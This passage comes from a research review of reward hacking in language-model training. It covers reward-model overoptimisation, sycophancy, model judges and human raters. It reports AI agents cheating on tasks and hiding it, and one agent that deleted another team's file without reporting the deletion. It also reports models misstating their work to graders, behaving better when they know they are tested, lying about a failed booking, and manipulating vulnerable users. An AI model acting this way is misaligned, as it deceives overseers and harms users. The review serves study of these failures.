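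In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of runs where the model's reasoning included the name of the online forum that the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

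A psychologist comparing two replies has little reason to mark one down for beginning with "Okay". The harm comes from repetition across thousands of replies, which a judge who sees one reply at a time can't detect. Baldo and colleagues therefore also tried longer episodes, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model could see the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

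### Adding several rewards together

As with the criteria in a rubric, adding several rewards into one total can hide differences that the individual rewards capture. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It could earn up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length gets the same total as a wrong answer that only has the right format, so training can't favour the correct one, even though the two differ in accuracy reward.

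Format and length are also easier to learn than mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy in training fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. On average across three test sets, it solved 55.9% of the problems before training and 37.5% after.

Once most answers are wrong, the problem is hard to undo, because when all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward and it has no influence on the update. The algorithm made a large difference, though. With PPO and the same equal weights, average accuracy was 54.3%.

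Giving accuracy a weight of 1.5 and the other two rewards 0.75 each raised GRPO's result only to 45.9%. Under those weights, a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted earns only the same total reward as a wrong answer that is both. Yuan and colleagues instead adjusted the weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that was lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. Average accuracy rose to 60.7%.

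Yuan and colleagues describe the equal-weights policy as stuck, since an answer that met all three criteria would score higher than its short, wrong ones. That explains only part of the result, because the equal-weights policy's test scores add up to about 2.26 points out of 3 and the adaptive policy's to about 2.00. The equal-weights policy was therefore better by the original reward, even though it was worse at math. Hard problems need long answers, which often ran into the length limit and lost the format point as well. The adaptive weights helped partly because they changed which answers the reward favored.

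The effect was weaker in other tests. A different model, with 7 billion parameters, improved at mathematics from 8.5% to 15.9% even with equal weights, and to 18.6% with adaptive weights. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, adaptive weights added less than one point out of 100.

### Repairs, and whether someone must notice the hack

Some repairs work only after someone, or some model, has noticed the hack. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, is one of these. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list:

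reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it. With this method, the final benchmark score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 for counselling and 60.5 instead of 54.8 for stories. The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have inflated the method's score, but scores from another developer's grader showed a similar gap, 4.06 against 3.54.

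The "Okay" habit spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covering it was added to the list. A hack that the proposing model can't recognise as bad will never get a penalty. A penalty also has to outweigh whatever reward the reward model gives for the habit, and some of the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

Correcting a reward model for known hacks may not stop a policy from finding others. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair compared a high-scoring answer that had none of the listed habits with an answer that had at least one. When they trained a new policy on the corrected reward model, the policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways. The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem, since the old and new reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6%.

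This is evidence against patching known hacks, but weaker evidence against fresh labels, meaning new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Fresh labels can work without anyone identifying a hack, as long as raters prefer answers without it. They fail where raters can't see the hack or are systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of RL into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4 × b × d for four rounds. They derived this from their curve, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, and didn't test it.

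Ensembles don't require anyone to notice the hack either. Developers train several reward models and use, for instance, the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models each give the plain email 2, and give an answer full of odd phrases 5, 1 and 1. Averaging the scores would favour the odd answer, at 2.3, but using the lowest score would favour the plain email, because the odd answer's lowest score is 1. This works when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from raters who liked the false promise, they will all score it highly. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

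Gradient regularisation instead changes the optimiser by penalising steep gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. A policy that exploits a narrow quirk of the reward model should lose its high score after such a change. Ackermann and colleagues proposed the method in 2026 to prevent reward hacking, and Yuan and colleagues group it with other constraints on optimisation. It doesn't require a list of hacks, but it can't correct a preference that the raters consistently hold. Myopic training also restricts the optimiser, and it removes the incentive for some hacks that nobody has noticed.

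Adaptive weights also work without anyone spotting a hack, provided each reward is sound. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check this, so errors in a reward can still reach the policy.

### Cheating by released agents

Tests of released models show how often reward hacking persists despite all of this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

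| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

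Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the large differences show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in capable agents. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5. Something its developer did may have helped, but the tracker doesn't show whether that was better approval, penalties for known cheats, or something else.

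Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and found that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened failure, although four models cheated more under those instructions. Agents also cheat more when they see others get away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

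A low cheating rate might also mean that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test of this, which peralice calls very tentative. After peralice added a line telling the agent that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, although the two tie on Gray Swan's tests.

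Evaluators can also miss cheating, as overseers can during training. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first thought the flags were mistakes, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the account misstated numbers in the code. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its cheating figures count only what its tools detected. If a developer's training penalises only the cheats that graders catch, it can lower the measured rate either by making the agent more honest or by making its cheating harder to spot.

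Gray Swan compares finished products whose training differs in many ways at once, so it can't isolate how approval affects cheating. That would take an experiment in which developers train copies of the same model on different approval signals and run them through the same scenarios. Baldo and colleagues did this for counselling replies and stories.

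## Human raters as the source of approval

Training on approval usually aims to produce an agent that behaves as people want, so the obvious raters are the people whose approval is sought. On some questions they can hardly be wrong. If clients find one apology colder than another, it is colder to them, and a model evaluator that scores it higher has made a mistake. Judging a task is also easier than demonstrating it, since, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, raters don't need to perform the task well themselves.

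Human raters' mistakes also tend to have different causes from the agent's. If the agent's training data contained an outdated refund policy, a judge built from the same model will probably share the error and accept the agent's false promise. The account manager may be tired or ill-informed, but nothing makes her errors match the agent's when training starts. The agent can still learn to exploit her errors, but only by encountering them during training.

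A person can also reject a response without knowing what is wrong with it, whereas Dynalize can penalise a habit only once a model has described it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 some expert testers said a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but nobody in the hands-on tests had explicitly flagged the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw the model days after launch.

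### How often raters agree

One rater's approval is a shaky basis for training if the next rater would have chosen differently. Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people guessing between two answers agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

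The figures depend heavily on the task. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, raters judged each piece of work against a series of pass-or-fail criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), experts in an occupation compared whole pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) had eight raters choose between replies in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. The remaining figure, from Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), is for HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies.

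| Judgment | Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this work meet a stated criterion? | Professionals in the field | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Which research report is better? | Experts | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Which piece of professional work is better? | Experts in the occupation | 71% | not given |
| Which reply do you prefer, asked twice? | The same people, three days apart | 68% | not given |
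| Which chatbot reply is more helpful? | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | not given |
| Which therapy reply is better? | Experts | not given | about 0 |

When Wu had 50 new crowdworkers judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

Raters who agree with each other 71% of the time can be more accurate than that figure suggests. If each rater independently had about an 82% chance of picking the better answer, two raters would agree about 71% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. But raters who share a mistake also agree with each other, so agreement alone can't show that they are right.

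The form of the question may affect agreement more than the rater's credentials do. The experts in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison on average and still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. The raters in *MKA* almost never disagreed, probably because each criterion was narrow and someone else had already decided which criteria mattered. Agreement also varied by subject. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

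Crowdworkers are a less reliable source than these experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts that other people had already coded, and they agreed with those coders less often than language models did.

### A preference for being agreed with

Mistakes that raters share do the most damage in training, and the best-studied candidate is a preference for sycophantic answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature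 changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies.

In a second experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. To get a persuasive sycophantic reply to each, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored these replies above bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so when they preferred a sycophantic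 reply, it must have persuaded them rather than flattered them.

AI assistants in 2023 readily backed down when users questioned their answers. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Training on human approval was only part of the cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its RL training. RL then increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

Later work suggests a weaker link between sycophancy and human preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to grade the validity of users' claims and how far each reply agreed with them. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points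 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' preference for agreement depends on who the raters are, what examples they see and what they are instructed to judge.

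Strong optimisation can amplify even a weak preference. Counting ties as half a win, the more agreeable reply wins 55.3% of the time in HH-RLHF. If two replies were equally likely at first and differed only in how agreeable they were, the best policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would give the more agreeable one 89% of the time. With Community Alignment's smaller gap, the figure would be 57%. Real replies differ in many other ways, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a skew in preference data changes behaviour.

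Sycophancy has also persisted in models released after 2023. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models from seven families agreed with a false opinion 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The models' training was the same with and without the profile, so raters can't be responsible for that increase.

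### Evaluators with three minutes

Even well-intentioned raters need time to check facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models and had people check their work before and after training. On one task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. They saw the model's choice, its argument and the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. On the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

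| Task, and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved of their work more often. With the first reward model, the evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests.

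In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and doubted that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because this is a feature of realistic human evaluation.

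Chandna and his colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story and using a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two settings.

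The original study therefore remains good evidence about hurried people, who accepted most of the trained story models' wrong answers, but weak evidence that a well-run training process produces such answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different setup. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, but misleading language also increased. On questions about politics, for instance, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

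### Approval from users

Users' ratings cost a developer nothing, and users know what they wanted from a conversation, but some users will reward responses that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it. In another, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

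The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data barely improved the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to spot.

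The experiment shows that a small number of users giving such feedback may be enough, but it can't show how many real people give it, because the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues consider paid raters safer in one respect, because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one rater. This protection weakens if raters chat with the model themselves and reveal personal details.

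Experiments with real users have produced milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction. Under the strongest version of this training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had often reacted with love to messages like "bye, sending love!". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of Meta's chatbots, explains that such signals mislead because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and seldom reward a clarifying question. After a failed experiment, Meta's developers stopped optimising directly for these signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

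### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

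The usual checks didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed these results against its testers' vague unease and decided to launch. Two days later it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when trial results look good.

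OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Still, users' approval misled the company in the trial, and probably also when it was used as a reward. The testers judged the model more accurately, perhaps because they spent a long time with it and asked whether it behaved as OpenAI intended, while users reacted to individual replies.

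### What expert judgment costs

Few people can do that kind of work, and their time is expensive. The rate in the title of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is the highest of several advertised rates. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for US-based work in law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform. Actual earnings may differ. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), this workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

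If an expert comparison takes an hour, as in *GDPval*, and an hour costs $300, then one comparison for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $10 million. Having three experts judge each pair would triple the cost.

Cheaper raters may use a language model to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste and displaying prompts as images, which reduce undisclosed AI use but don't end it. Suggestions from a model also affect raters when they are shown openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Models appeared much more accurate when scored against these labels. A developer who pays for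 human judgment because its errors are independent of a model's may therefore get labels that repeat some of the model's errors.

### Errors that better raters would and wouldn't fix

Time and expertise help most when the rater could in principle work out the right answer. Readers with no time limit had supplied the correct answers to Wen's story questions, so the evaluators mainly lacked time. Crowdworkers judging misconceptions would probably have done better if they could have looked things up. Extra raters also help with careless mistakes.

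Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions, especially about values, without holding any opinion on them, so even careful raters can be inconsistent. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Hiring more raters of the same kind would reproduce that lean.

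Wu found that raters also have limited insight into their own reasons. The crowdworkers chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice on a separate page, which sometimes secretly showed the reply they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors. The experiment suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check those choices. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came afterward.

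A developer may not notice unstable labels, because they barely change the results of the standard accuracy test. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the easiest 30% left it largely intact. Raters are least consistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences after three days but only 58.6% of their slight ones. The researchers tested models only on the strong preferences. This made the test cleaner, but a developer who trained only on such preferences would give the policy no direct guidance on close calls.

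Extra time doesn't help a rater who lacks the necessary information. The user whose booking failed could think for an hour without discovering the error, but would see it quickly in the tool's log. Raters also can't see harm that appears only after they give their rating, although developers can show them simulated consequences.

Using expert raters also does not settle questions on which informed people disagree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated emotional support from language models. Kappa for how well a reply soothed the user was 0.80 between two experts and 0.53 between the average lay and average expert ratings. The figures for how far a reply endorsed the user's view, the quality closest to sycophancy, were 0.40 and 0.41, so lay people agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This result is only suggestive, because the comparison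 covers just 60 cases and averaging tends to raise agreement.

Strong optimisation also exaggerates genuine differences in preference between groups of raters. If 60% of raters prefer blunt replies and 40% prefer gentle ones, the policy may end up blunt almost every time. None of the raters has made a mistake, so better raters wouldn't change the result. The developer would have to decide whose approval counts or train the policy to answer the two groups differently. The second option would also give the policy the information it needs to exploit each group separately.

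## Model evaluators as the source of approval

Model evaluators already cost much less than human raters in 2023, when Lee and colleagues put the price of comparing two summaries at about $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for GPT-4. They are also faster. Jiang, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) that collecting new human labels for every update of a reward model takes a long time.

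A model can also read material that nobody would pay a person to read. Li and colleagues say that having people compare long conversations is prohibitively expensive, because two conversations may differ slightly at many points. Suppose the renewals agent exchanges thirty emails with a client and looks something up before each one. The account manager might read only the last email, but a model evaluator can read all thirty and the record of every lookup, and could detect that the agent never checked the refund policy.

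A written standard is easier to inspect than a rater's taste. If the account manager marks an email down, the developer may never learn the real reason. Asking her may not help, since Wu's raters readily defended choices they hadn't made. Anyone can read a model evaluator's instructions, and the developer can change one line, run the evaluator on the same thousand emails and see which scores change. Nobody can run this test on a crowd of raters, though it doesn't prove that the evaluator follows its instructions.

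In specialised fields, the model may know more than the raters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the benchmark questions correctly. Most crowdworkers would presumably do far worse. Some Colombian lawyers would probably do better, but a developer who needs 100,000 judgments will have trouble hiring enough of them.

The savings shrink if the evaluator reasons at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran such a judge for about 120 hours on as many machines as they used to train the policy. Having the judge compare answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, made training about six times slower.

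### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues trained policies on human labels and on AI labels, and had people evaluate the results. The largest of three PaLM 2 models from Google supplied the AI labels, and the smallest was trained as the policy. For the first two tasks, the table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained policy's output to the original's. For the third, it gives the share of replies that people rated harmless, which was 64% before training.

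| Task | AI labels that matched people's | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness is larger than chance would explain. The agreement with human labels is better than it looks, because people labelling the same summaries agreed with each other only 73–77% of the time.

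Training on either AI or human labels also made the policy's summaries longer, so a bias towards long answers doesn't distinguish model evaluators from people. The original policy's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the shares of 71% and 73% fell to 59% and 61%, so more than half of the improvement over an even split may have come from length. They warn that the adjustment is imperfect.

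The labelling model's size greatly affected how often its labels matched people's. For summaries, the medium-sized model's labels matched 73.8% of the time, and the smallest model's matched 62.7%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared newer models with a stronger human standard, the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each disagreed with the majority on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people. It is also a little harsh to call the minority's answer an error when 100 people split 55 to 45.

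### A preference for familiar text

A model evaluator might favour its own answers. Researchers can't measure this by counting how often it picks them, because its answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of older open-weight models, where a family is a developer's series of related models. The models judged answers from their own family and from the others, but never their own answers. A simple comparison of each judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this comparison couldn't separate bias from answer quality.

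Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated answers from the same model family. In this comparison, all four families showed a bias, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Controlling for answer quality and length barely changed the bias.

Familiarity may explain much of the bias. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, although they don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that the style of an answer and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference.

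Earlier studies probably also exaggerated self-preference by counting judges' mistakes as favouritism. A model that answers a question wrongly is often a poor judge of other answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, such mistakes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

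Self-preference beyond what confusion explains may be larger in more capable models. On one dataset of open-ended requests, Roytburg and colleagues found none in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. These results cover only one model family and one dataset, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable judges will be fairer.

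Results for more recent models conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten models gave to their own and other models' answers. GPT-5.5 scored its own higher by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51, while Grok 4.3 scored its own lower by 0.67. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears under controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even after controls for position and generosity. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce the bias. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it either.

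Self-preference distorts public rankings of models more directly than it distorts training. A ranking compares answers from different developers' models, whereas in RL the policy usually writes all the answers being compared. If every answer gets an extra half point for coming from the evaluator's model family, the bonus doesn't affect what the policy learns. But if the evaluator gives more predictable emails higher scores, the policy will learn to write predictable emails.

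Some judges are also highly sensitive to the order of the answers. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would reverse it only half the time, so position must have influenced the judges, and they chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, turns each reversal into a tie. This removes the bias but also discards any information in those verdicts about which answer was better. The problem may be smaller in larger models. Lee and colleagues' largest model chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time, compared with 56% for their smallest.

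### Mistakes that models share

An evaluator with a taste for familiar phrasing can still mark down a false statement, but not if it shares the policy's mistaken belief.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They adjusted for accuracy because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Nine models then judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to exam questions were correct. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the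 small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

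Models' errors also overlap in other fields. When models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A panel of judges therefore helps less than its size suggests. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

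independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with uncorrelated errors would count as nine votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel outright. The fifteen models tested on Colombian law followed the same pattern. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, well below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of them had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

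Kohli's figure for human annotators is 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favors people, because their own majority defines the right answer, but the gap suggests that several people add more information than several models do.

Developers might hope to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a judge from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. Suppose two models check the same false claims, and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both accept a false claim is

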